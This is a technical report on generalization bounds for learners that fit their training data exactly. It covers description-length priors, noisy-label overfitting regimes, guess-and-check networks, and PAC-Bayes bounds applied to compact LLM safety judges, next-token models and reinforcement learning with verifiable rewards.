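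ε = 1 − (P(h)·δ)^(1/n) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds at once for every classifier with zero training error. The term ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln N, so the limit is looser for classifiers with smaller weight P(h). Equal weights of 1/N give the original theorem, and unequal weights allow the list of classifiers to be infinite.

For the engineer, suppose the k-th class gets total weight 1/(k(k + 1)), divided equally among its members, so that the totals add up to 1 over all k. For a perfect fit from the 20th class, the logarithmic term in the limit is then ln(420) + ln(1,000,000) = 19.9, and the limit is 0.23% instead of 0.17%. With this increase of 0.06 percentage points, the limit holds even if the engineer keeps enlarging the class, provided that the engineer chose the sequence of classes in advance.

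The weights do not have to represent anyone's beliefs, and choosing them badly makes the bound loose but not invalid. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this approach, in which a learner prefers some solutions without excluding the rest, "soft inductive biases", and argues that such bounds can explain much of the behavior that people find puzzling in neural networks.

One general way to choose weights is by description length. If a classifier takes b bits to write down in a fixed programming language, in which no program is the beginning of another, the weights 2⁻ᵇ add up to at most 1. The penalty is then b ln 2, or about 0.693·b. A program of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples has an error limit of 0.70%. A program that takes one bit for each label it reproduces has an error limit of at least 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. A perfect fit is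 therefore evidence only to the extent that the classifier is shorter than the list of labels. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) states that in the realizable setting, where some program of b bits is always right, the shortest program that fits the sample has expected error at most ε after on the order of b/ε examples.

With prior weights, the theorem passes the random-label test. If the ten categories are equally likely, each classifier matches 50,000 random labels with probability 10^(−50,000), so the expected total weight of all the perfect fits is also 10^(−50,000). By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 99%, every perfect fit has a weight below 100 times that figure. The theorem's limit on the error is then about 90%, whatever weights we chose. On the true labels, a perfect fit may have a much larger weight, which would lower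 the limit.

A prior over a network's parameters can play the same role as a prior over programs. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that draws all the parameters at random and keeps the first draw that fits the data. Suppose a fraction v of all parameter settings computes the correct function. On average over samples, at most a fraction e^(−εn) of the settings have true error above ε and still fit all n examples. The correct settings greatly outnumber these when e^(−εn) is much smaller than v, which happens when ε exceeds about ln(1/v)/n.

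The theorem shows that v is surprisingly large if a small network can produce the labels, because a big network can contain the small one in very many ways. If the big network has width W and depth D, and the small one has width w and depth d, the error is of order w·d·W·D/n, up to logarithms and for predictions within a fixed tolerance. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product w·d·W·D is 300,000, while the big network has about ten million parameters. The learner does not need to know that the small network exists. The method is infeasible as an algorithm, so the theorem describes a typical perfect fit and does not predict what a particular training procedure will find.

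### Independent examples from one source

Suppose a data set of 10,000 examples contains only 1,000 distinct ones, drawn independently and each copied ten times. A classifier that gets one copy right gets all ten right, so a classifier with true error rate ε fits the whole data set with probability (1 − ε)^1,000. With a million classifiers, the 95% confidence bound on the true error of one that fits the data is 1.7%, ten times the bound for 10,000 independent examples.

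Duplicates are a bigger problem when they fall on both sides of a split between training and test data. If we randomly divide a large file of this kind in half, a test example has at least one copy in the training half with probability 1 − 2⁻⁹, or 99.8%. A lookup table that guesses on the rest has a test error of about 0.1%, but it would be wrong half the time on new cases from a source with many possible inputs. Even if the engineers froze the table before the test, as the rule of three requires, they would underestimate its error, because the test examples are not independent of the training examples.

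Even without duplicates, a classifier with zero training error can have a high error rate when the source changes. If the new source makes no case more than c times as probable as the old one did, an error of ε on the old source becomes at most c·ε on the new one. With c = 10, the 0.17% limit becomes 1.7%. But no finite c exists if the new source produces cases that the old one never does. In the earlier threshold problem, the source has a gap between 0.35 and 0.45. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.44. A learner that puts its cut-off midway between the nearest positive and negative examples will place it near 0.40. Its true error on this source is zero, since no cases fall between the two cut-offs. If a new source draws uniformly from the gap, the same classifier is wrong about 40% of the time, and no amount of data from the old source would reveal this.

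### Exact fits to noisy labels

If each label flips independently with probability η = 10%, every classifier has a true error of at least 10%, so no valid limit can be lower. A fixed classifier fits n noisy labels with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so with high probability any perfect fit has a prior weight P(h) of at most about 0.9ⁿ, and the limit 1 − (P(h)·δ)^(1/n) is at least about 10%. Unlike in the realizable setting, ln(1/P(h)) for a perfect fit grows in proportion to n, so dividing it by n leaves a constant.

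The nearest-neighbor rule gives each new case the label of the closest training example. It has zero training error if no input occurs twice with different labels. When the data are dense enough, the neighbor has the same correct label as the new case, so the rule errs only if exactly one of the two labels was flipped. Its error is therefore near

2η(1 − η),

which is 18% at η = 10%. The excess error is 8 percentage points, and more data doesn't reduce it. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the general version in 1967, with the average of 2η(1 − η) over all cases when the noise varies.

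Choosing the shortest program that fits the sample leads to the same 18%. Manoj and Srebro proved that the error of this rule approaches 2η(1 − η) when a program of fixed length computes the noise-free rule. One way to fit 10,000 examples perfectly is to add a list of the roughly 1,000 inputs with flipped labels to the noise-free program, which takes about 30,000 bits if each input needs 30 bits to identify. New cases would almost never match an input on the list, so the error would stay close to 10%. A much shorter program instead adds a pseudo-random function that flips each label 10% of the time, with a seed for which the flips match the noise in the sample. The probability that a random function matches is 2^(−n·H(η)), where H(0.1) = 0.469 is the entropy of a 10% coin in bits, so a seed of about 4,690 bits is enough. This function also flips 10% of the labels on new cases, and those flips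 are unrelated to the noise there, so the error rises to about 18%.

At 0.469 bits per example, the prior-weight limit is 1 − 2^(−0.469), or 27.8%. It applies to any source on which some short program has 10% error, even if the errors are not random.

Preferring simple classifiers works well under noise if we don't insist on a perfect fit. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyze a family of rules that minimize

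λ·(bits to describe h) + (bits to list the training mistakes of h).

As λ goes to zero, the rule picks the simplest perfect fit. At λ = 1 it minimizes the total number of bits needed to reproduce the labels. For L* = 10%, the worst limit of the error as n grows, over all sources and prior weights, is 27.8% at λ = 1 and 47.8% at λ = 1/2. This limit rises to 100% as λ goes to zero, so the shortest-program weights do much better than the worst ones. If λ grows like √n, the error approaches L*, and the excess error is of order 1/√n up to logarithms. On a realizable problem, the simplest perfect fit would have an error of order 1/n.

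*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners on one noisy problem. Each input has one informative feature, which takes eight values, and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. The best possible error is 15%. Each learner trains on 4,096 examples.

| Learner | Training error | True error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize and smooth | 0.1% | 15.1% | 0.1% |
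| Random forest | 0.1% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.1% | 21.4% | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% |

We would expect the remaining 0.1% training error from about four pairs of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Like a lookup table, the memorize-and-smooth learner returns the stored label for any input it has stored. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative feature. This example shows that storing noisy labels is harmless if the stored labels have almost no influence on predictions for new inputs.

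Nikolaou proves that every learner that fits the sample exactly retains the same amount of information about the noise, here 0.595 bits per example. The learners differ in how much their predictions on new inputs change when we retrain them on a different sample. Two nearest-neighbor classifiers trained on independent samples disagree on 30% of new cases, and two random forests on 1.4%. We can measure this disagreement without new labels by training on two halves of the data. On 15 real data sets with label noise, choosing among large models by this disagreement gave 60% less regret (extra error from a poor choice) than choosing by a held-out validation set. The method can fail if both halves lead to the same mistake, because the classifiers then agree.

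### Fits that approach the noise floor

*Benign overfitting* occurs when a predictor fits noisy data exactly and its excess error still goes to zero. Mathematicians understand it best in linear regression with squared loss, where a label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². No predictor can have an expected loss below σ². If there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice has the smallest sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions under which this choice is nearly optimal.

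Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, explain the conditions by dividing the features into a few strong ones that carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones that absorb the noise. Zhou and colleagues plot an example with 600 training cases and noise variance 0.5. It has one feature of variance 1 with a true weight of 1, and 12,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0025 each.

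The weak features of a single training case form a vector with squared length of about 12,000 × 0.0025 = 30. We can move the prediction on one training case by r by adding r/30 times that case's vector to the weights. This hardly affects the predictions on other cases, because the vectors of different cases are almost perpendicular. Fitting all 600 noise values this way takes weights whose squares add up to about 600 × 0.5/30 = 10. On a new case, these weights add an error with variance 0.0025 × 10 = 0.025. The weight on the strong feature shrinks from 1 to about 0.95, which adds another 0.002. The expected loss is therefore about 0.53, close to the floor of 0.50, while the training loss is exactly zero.

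The method needs many more weak features than examples, so that each one fits only a little of the noise. It also needs their total variance, here 30, to be much smaller than n, or the learner would also use them to fit the signal.

The optimistic-rate bound for this setting, L ≤ (√L̂ + R)² apart from lower-order terms, becomes L ≤ R² when the training loss L̂ is zero. In the realizable setting R² shrinks like 1/n, but with noise it cannot. The true loss L is at least σ², so any valid R² must be at least about σ² as well. In the example, R² is approximately the sum of squared weights times the total variance of the weak features, divided by n:

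10 × 30/600 = 0.5.

This equals the noise variance. Doubling the number of examples doubles the noise to fit, so the squared weights add up to 20 and R² is still 0.5. Without noise, the squared weights would never need to add up to more than 1, the total for the true weights, so R² would be at most 30/n. This is the fast rate, and it gives at most 5% at 600 examples and 0.5% at 6,000.

A bound that stays near σ² is useful only if its constant is exactly right. With a factor of 2 in front of R², the bound in the example would be 1.0, twice the lowest achievable loss. The general bound for smooth losses has a far larger factor, so it could not have shown that any exact fit to noisy data is close to optimal.

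Zhou and colleagues also show that under these conditions, once the learner may use weights as large as the true ones, allowing larger weights lowers the training loss from about σ² to zero but leaves the true loss roughly the same. Zero training loss on such a problem is therefore not evidence that the predictor is accurate, or that fitting the data exactly has made it worse.

### Tempered and harmful fits

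Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that most exact fits in practice are not benign. They call a fit *tempered* if its error approaches a constant between the best possible error and the error of guessing. They call it *catastrophic* if its error approaches that of guessing in classification, or grows without limit in regression. The nearest-neighbor rule is tempered.

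Their main theoretical example is kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases. Using approximations from statistical physics, they found that the loss of an exact fit approaches α·σ² if the kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/i^α, for α > 1. For the Laplace kernel in k dimensions, α = 1 + 1/k, so the excess loss is σ²/k, which is 100% of the noise floor in one dimension and 10% in ten. For the smoother Gaussian kernel, the loss of an exact fit diverges.

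They then trained image networks to zero error on CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped. As the training set grew, the test error on clean labels leveled off above zero, and it rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. The nearest-neighbor rule's error rises at the same rate because it copies the flipped labels. On a different image task, networks that stopped training before reaching zero training error approached zero test error despite the flipped labels, and were more accurate than networks trained to zero error. All the experiments used data sets of at most moderate size.

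High dimension often reduces the excess error of classifiers that fit noisy training labels perfectly. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) studies a classifier that connects neighboring training points with flat pieces and predicts the label with the higher value on the piece. In k dimensions, its excess error is at most about √(8/(k + 2)) times the average noise variance, which is η(1 − η) = 0.09 when 10% of labels are flipped. The bound is about 7.3 percentage points for k = 10 and 2.5 for k = 100. The nearest-neighbor rule has an excess error of 8 points in every dimension.

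In a fixed dimension, smoothness alone does not make an exact fit benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a range of ways to measure smoothness, the smoothest function through noisy data keeps a constant excess loss as n grows, as does any exact fit whose roughness is within a constant factor of the minimum. A smooth function that passes through a wrong value must also be wrong nearby. Each of n points in a fixed region has its own neighborhood with probability of order 1/n, and a constant fraction of the points are noisy, so the bad neighborhoods have a constant total probability. A benign fit in low dimension would need spikes at the noisy points so narrow that they hardly affect new cases.

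Even for linear models, whether an exact fit generalizes well can depend on the distribution of the inputs. Barzilai and Shamir extended benign overfitting from the sum of squared weights to many other measures of size, with inputs that need not be Gaussian, but the extension fails for the sum of absolute weights. If each feature is plus or minus a fixed number, the excess loss of the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can grow at least like σ²·ln n. Earlier work had proved that the same rule can be benign for Gaussian inputs. A practitioner can't distinguish these two cases from a training error of zero alone.

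*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered behavior for networks with binary weights, both for the smallest network that fits a noisy sample and for one drawn at random from all that fit. Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights and bound how often a random exact fit disagrees with the noise-free function. If a fraction q of the labels is corrupted, their upper bound levels off at order W·q, where W is the width, instead of falling like 1/n. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if well under one label in 1,000 is wrong.

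### Three meanings of "does not overfit"

Saying that a model does not overfit can mean that its training and test errors are close, that its excess error is small, or that its true error is small. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* defines overfitting by the gap between training and test performance, which Zhang and colleagues call the generalization error. *What is overfitting?* (2021) notes that definitions also compare a model's error with the best possible error. According to *Deep learning* (2021), people often use "overfitting" for both a suspiciously good fit and the poor predictions they expect to follow. The phrase "benign overfitting" makes sense only if overfitting means the good fit alone.

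The next table applies the three meanings to examples from this report. In every row except the one for thresholds, L* is for a class that contains the noise-free rule.

| Classifier | Training error | True error | Gap | L* | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, 10% of labels flipped | 0% | 18% | 18% | 10% | 8% |
| Benign exact fit, 10% of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
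| Network fitted to random labels, ten categories | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Best threshold when the true rule is an interval | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Random guessing on a realizable problem | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The network fitted to random labels has the largest gap but no excess error, because no classifier could do better. Random guessing has no gap and the largest excess error. For any classifier with zero training error, the gap equals the true error, so a bound on the gap cannot be below L*. If the problem is also realizable, the excess error equals the true error too, and the three meanings coincide. This may be why researchers never had to separate them in the theory of realizable learning.

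The generalization gap and the excess error also require different measurements. A fresh test set gives an estimate of the true error, and subtracting the training error estimates the gap. The excess error depends on L*, which a test set does not measure. If the class is small relative to n, its lowest training error is a good estimate of L*. If the class can fit any labels, its lowest training error is zero whatever L* is, so a test error of 10% could be entirely noise or entirely excess error.

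Labeling some cases twice can help to separate label noise from error that a better classifier could remove. If two annotators each make independent mistakes at rate η, they disagree on a fraction 2η(1 − η) of the cases. A disagreement rate of 18% therefore points to η = 10%, and a classifier with a test error of 10% on such labels is about as good as any classifier can be. If the annotators never disagree, and they don't share mistakes, a better classifier could in principle remove the whole 10%.

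## Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly

To apply the fast-rate bound to a neural network that fits its training data perfectly, we need the size N of its class. A network with 100 inputs, one layer of 1,000 hidden units and one output unit, whose sign is the predicted label, has 102,001 parameters, including a constant term (a *bias*) for each unit. If each parameter can take 256 values, there are 256^102,001 settings, and ln N is about 565,600. With 100,000 examples, slightly fewer than one per parameter, the bound on the error of a perfect fit is 566%, which guarantees nothing.

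This count treats every parameter setting as a different classifier, although huge numbers of settings compute the same function. We can instead set each function's prior weight to the probability that random parameters produce it, which can be far larger than 1/N for simple functions.

### Guess and check

Madhow and Wang's learner in the previous section, which draws random networks until one fits the training set, uses a method called *guess and check*. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a bound for the single network that the search returns. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true labeling rule. If p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, then

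n = (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the proof, we can imagine drawing the sequence of random networks before we see the sample. Among the first τ networks, with τ about ln(2/δ)/p, at least one computes the true rule with probability 1 − δ/2. That network fits every sample, so the search stops there or earlier. The learner therefore picks a perfect fit from a list of τ networks that does not depend on the data, and the finite-class bound applies with τ in place of N. If p is one in a million and δ = 0.05, the list has about 3.7 million networks, and about 2,500 examples are enough for an error of 1%.

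The bound is useful only if p is not too small, which requires redundant parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of bits. Suppose every string has 1,000 bits and the computer stops reading at the first end marker. If the true rule needs 30 bits including the marker, the other 970 can be anything, so a random string computes the rule with probability at least 2⁻³⁰. Then ln(1/p) is at most 21 nats, compared with 693 from counting strings. The advantage disappears if each program has only one string and we draw uniformly from the valid programs. It also disappears if the learner looks for the most probable string that fits the data, because all strings are equally probable. Guess and check works because it samples functions in proportion to how many strings compute them.

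### A small network inside a large one

In a neural network, the redundancy comes from unused units. Suppose a network with ten hidden units, which Buzaglo and colleagues call the *teacher*, computes the true labels. The *student* is a network with 1,000 hidden units that we draw at random, with each weight equally likely to take any of 256 values, including zero.

The student computes the teacher's function if its first ten hidden units copy the teacher's and its output weights on the other 990 are zero. Copying the hidden units fixes 100 weights and a bias for each, or 1,010 parameters. The output unit has another 1,001 fixed parameters, which are the teacher's ten output weights and bias, and 990 zeros. The remaining 99,990 parameters can have any value, so p is at least 256^(−2,011) and ln(1/p) is at most about 11,150 nats.

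Buzaglo and colleagues give a second formula, for networks that multiply the input of each hidden unit by an adjustable scale. Batch normalization, a common training technique, adds such scales. If a unit's scale and bias are both zero, its output is zero (for activation functions that map zero to zero), so its outgoing weights have no effect. The formula counts two parameters for every unit in the student, plus the teacher's weights. Here that is 3,012 parameters, or about 16,700 nats.

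| | Plain network | Network with scaled units |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 102,001 | 103,002 |
| Nats, counting all settings | 565,600 | 571,200 |
| Nats, ln(1/p) | 11,150 | 16,700 |
| Error limit at 100,000 examples, all settings | 566% | 571% |
| Error limit at 100,000 examples, guess and check | 11.2% | 16.7% |

With one hidden layer, the scales make the bound worse, because zeroing an unused unit's scale and bias adds more to the bound than zeroing its one outgoing weight. Scales help in deeper networks, where turning off an unused unit without them means zeroing its outgoing weight to every teacher unit in the next layer. For three hidden layers of 1,000 units and a teacher with ten units in each, the bound is about 122,000 nats without scales and about 40,000 with them. Counting all parameter settings gives 11.7 million nats in either case.

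If we knew the teacher's size, we could search only networks with ten hidden units. The log of the number of weight settings for such a network is 5,700 nats, so guess and check with the large plain network needs about twice as many examples as this search. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks with one hidden layer and continuous weights. It replaces the number of weight values with a margin, which measures how far the training cases are from the teacher's boundaries. With Gaussian inputs, the margins were so small that the bound was no better than the one for weights with about 256 possible values.

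### Error of exactly zero

In noise-free regression, a random perfect fit can have no error at all after finitely many examples. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider labels that are real numbers and a model that some parameter setting matches everywhere. Let D be the number of parameters, and let D₀ be the dimension of the set of correct settings. If the learner picks a random setting from those that fit the sample exactly, its error is zero with probability one as soon as

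n ≥ D − D₀ + 1.

Each example is an equation that the parameters must satisfy. The wrong parameter settings that still fit form a set whose dimension drops by at least one with each new random example. After D − D₀ + 1 examples, that dimension is at most D₀ − 1, while the set of correct settings, which always fit, has dimension D₀. Some wrong settings may still fit, but a random draw from all the settings that fit has probability zero of choosing one, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of lying on a given line.

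This applies to the plain network above if its output is a real number and its activation function is smooth, such as the hyperbolic tangent. The network has 99,990 free parameters, so D₀ is at least 99,990 and D − D₀ is at most 2,011, the same count as in the bound for guess and check. A random exact fit is therefore perfect after 2,012 examples, although the network has 102,001 parameters.

The theorem is consistent with the 1/n lower bound for classification because an exact real-valued label fixes one parameter in terms of the others, whereas a yes-or-no label only excludes a region of settings. For a threshold on a line, for example, a gap always remains between the nearest positive and negative examples. The theorem also requires noiseless labels, inputs with a probability density, and a model that is an analytic function of its parameters, which excludes the widely used rectified linear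 units. Yoshida and colleagues also allow settings that are only near an exact fit. If changing the parameters by a distance r changes the output by at most q·r, a random setting within r of an exact fit has a loss of at most (qr)², except with probability of order r.

### Assuming a small teacher

The guess-and-check theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some network is always right. To give a useful number, it also assumes that a small network is enough. With ten units in the first hidden layer, the labels can depend on only ten combinations of the 100 inputs. Buzaglo and colleagues argue that narrow layers are less restrictive for many real data sets, which vary in only a few directions, and for image networks, which start from three color channels. The learner doesn't need to know the teacher or its size.

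Nobody has identified such a teacher for a real data set, because no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. Buzaglo and colleagues instead inserted the number of ImageNet training images and the measured test error of a standard network into the bound, then solved for the teacher's size. For ResNet-18, with a test error of 30%, the result was a teacher with an eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet-50, at 25%, it was a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. Networks of that size can compute complicated functions, so the bound doesn't require an absurdly simple rule, but the calculation isn't evidence that these teachers exist.

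If the best teacher makes some mistakes, guess and check can stop at the first network whose training error is below a threshold. Buzaglo and colleagues get a sample size that grows like 1/ε² in this case, and they ask whether a better rate is possible. The finite-class inequality from the section on intermediate rates seems to give a partial answer. It holds for every network on the list, with τ in place of N, so the sample size grows roughly like 1/ε as long as the teacher's error is small compared with ln(τ/δ)/n.

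### Random fits and trained networks

In practice, people train networks with gradient descent, which changes the parameters step by step to reduce the training loss. It does not draw a perfect fit at random. Buzaglo and colleagues respond with a bound on the share of bad fits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, a fraction below δ of all perfect fits, weighted by how often random draws produce them, has an error above ε, where

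δ = 2·e^(−(εn − ln(1/p))/6).

For the plain network with two million examples and ε = 1%, the share of bad fits is below 10⁻⁶⁴⁰. A training method would have to be strongly biased toward bad fits to end up at one. A bad outcome therefore seems unlikely, but it is still possible, because a region's share of random draws is not the probability that gradient descent ends there.

Experiments give some direct support. Buzaglo and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on small problems, and that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with gradient descent. They could use only a few dozen training examples. If a random network matched each of 30 binary labels independently with probability 1/2, the search would need about a billion draws. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) and Mingard and colleagues (2021) had earlier made comparisons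 on larger problems by approximating the random networks with Gaussian processes, which usually requires infinitely wide layers.

These results suggest that much of the preference for simple functions comes from the network's design rather than the training method. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because networks of different designs fitted the same images perfectly but differed widely in test error. Yoshida and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental cases in which the bias of gradient descent does not improve generalization. But nobody has compared random and trained fits on a data set of ordinary size, and the theorem for random fits does not cover trained networks.

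### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds don't require a teacher, and they apply to any training method. We fix a prior distribution P over classifiers before seeing the data. The learner may then choose any distribution Q over classifiers, and the penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over h drawn from Q. If Q always returns one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the penalty for prior weights. If Q is P restricted to the networks that fit the sample perfectly, the divergence is ln(1/v), where v is the probability that a network drawn from P fits the sample. Networks that compute the true rule always fit, so v is at least p.

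Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compare several versions of the bound. Let

K = KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ),

and let L and L̂ be the true and training error, averaged over Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slow form holds for all Q at once:

L ≤ L̂ + √(K/(2n)).

The fast form bounds a different measure of the distance between the two errors:

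kl(L̂‖L) ≤ K/n, where kl(q‖r) = q·ln(q/r) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

At zero training error, kl(0‖L) is −ln(1 − L), so L is at most 1 − e^(−K/n), which is less than K/n. At other training errors we have to solve for L numerically. Since kl(q‖r) is at least 2(q − r)², the fast form is never worse than the slow one. The next table compares the two forms for a divergence of 1,000 nats, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

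| Training error | Limit from the slow form | Limit from the fast form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| 30% | 37.1% | 36.7% |

With a million examples and zero training error, the slow form gives a limit of 2.2% and the fast form gives 0.10%. The fast form adapts to the training error, as the relative deviation bounds do.

The fast form passes the random-label test, as prior weights do, because a random network is very unlikely to fit random labels. The probability v that a random network fits the true labels could be much larger, but we can't measure it by drawing networks if it is as small as e^(−1,000). PAC-Bayes also bounds the average error over Q, while the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues covers a single draw.

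Practical bounds for large models therefore use one trained network and a short description of it. The penalty for a description of b bits is about b·ln 2, as with the programs in the previous section. The bounds differ mainly in how they shorten the description.

### Judges with a hundred-bit description

A *judge* here is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and decides whether the exchange is safe. Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four sets of labeled examples. The existing model is part of the prior and takes no bits to describe, so only the changes made in training add bits.

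The usual method for training such changes, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, produced descriptions of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest data set. The limit on the error was 100% in every case. Lamb and colleagues used a far smaller adaptation, with as few as one adjustable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, they rounded each number to two bits and stored one 16-bit scale for all of them, or 80 bits in all. Recording the length of the code, the random seed and the choice of settings brings the total to roughly 100 bits.

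They used a bound equivalent to the fast form, but the training error was not near zero. On BeaverTails, with 300,567 training examples, the compact judges had test errors of 16% to 21%, and the bounds were 17% to 23%. The penalty is so small that each bound is within about two percentage points of the training error. More examples would hardly lower the bounds, so a substantially lower bound would require a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

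On Egida, with 792 examples, test errors were 14% to 20%, and the bound's upper limits on error were 36% to 40%. A judge with a 100-bit description and no training errors on the same sample would have had a limit of about 9%. Versions of the bound with a plain square root gave limits only about 1.5 percentage points higher on average across the experiments, as we would expect at these error rates.

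A held-out test can give a tighter limit on the error rate when samples are small. One judge misjudged 16.8% of Egida's 196 test cases, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of 25.5% on its error rate, compared with 36.7% from the description length. On BeaverTails, with 33,396 test cases, the two methods give almost the same limit for the same judge. Lamb and colleagues point out that their method uses every labeled example for training and relates the limit to the complexity of the adaptation, which a held-out test cannot do.

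The existing model adds nothing to the bound only if its makers fixed it without using the sample. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of their data sets being part of its training data, but they could not rule it out from the published models. If the sample was included, the prior depends on it and the theorem does not apply.

### Next-token prediction

Language models first learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. This training changes every parameter, so the trained model cannot be described as a small change to an existing one. Even with each parameter rounded to four bits, the length of the description grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

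*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its training process instead of its parameters. At each step, the model being described, called the student, generates candidate training texts from pseudorandom numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher, here a second model trained on real text, accepts one candidate by a rule that makes the accepted text a random sample from the teacher. The student trains on that text, and the description records only which candidate the teacher accepted. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero when the two models nearly agree. We can rebuild the student without the teacher by regenerating the accepted texts and repeating the training.

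For models with 100 million parameters and two billion training tokens, describing the student took ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than coding the actual training text. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. The description specifies the student rather than a model trained in the ordinary way. Writing it out in full could take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues simulate the process and compute the description's length.

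Their bound for language models combines a linear term with a square root. Let C be the description length in nats, plus a small confidence term, per training token. The test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,

where V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. In their main comparison, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens. At one bit per parameter, C is then about 0.035. With the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary, the linear term is 0.38 nats and the square-root term at least 0.26. At four bits per parameter, the two are 1.5 and at least 0.53. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

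The new descriptions took about one bit per parameter or less, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. The resulting bounds improved with scale and were lower than those from four-bit rounding, even under the generous assumption that rounding does not harm the model. The linear term is currently larger, but if C keeps falling, the square-root term will dominate and the gap will shrink at the slow rate.

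The training loss in these experiments is not near zero, and no predictor could have a true loss near zero on this task. The loss on a token is ln(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave it. Suppose 60% of writers continue a sentence with "tea" and 40% with "coffee". The best prediction gives those probabilities, and its average loss is 0.67 nats. The best single-word guess would be wrong 40% of the time. The expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and more data and a larger class can reduce only the divergence. In the terms of this report, the labels are noisy, so L* is positive for every class.

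A model can still lower its training loss below this floor by memorizing the text. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty for the description rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

### Tasks with a pass-or-fail check

When a program checks the answer, the best possible failure rate can be zero even though many different answers are right. A unit test, for example, accepts any correct program, so the model does not have to reproduce the particular one that somebody wrote.

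Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived bounds for models trained on such tasks with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that pass. Starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, they trained one version with a large adaptation, then a second with a very small adaptation to imitate the first. The small adaptation had 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The second version kept 84% to 97% of the first's accuracy, and its description was on average almost 15,000 times shorter.

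A language model samples its answers at random, so even a fixed model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used for sampling as a second input, drawn before training and independent of the model. They apply Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the choice of problems and once to the random numbers, with prior weights in both. They estimate each model's accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 training problems.

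This is the slow form, and the failure rates were well above zero. On the database task, for example, the small version's average reward was 0.64, while a perfect model would score 1. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training.

The next table applies their formula to each task, with a failure probability of 5%. The last column shows the limit the fast form would give on the failure rate if a model with an equally short description had solved every training problem.

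| Task | Training problems | Description in bits | Accuracy margin, slow form | Limit on failures after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points | 1.2% |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points | 0.48% |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points | 0.59% |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points | 0.22% |

About 2.2 points of each margin come from estimating the accuracy on only 4,096 problems. The rest of each margin shrinks like 1/√n, while the last column shrinks like 1/n apart from a small logarithmic term.

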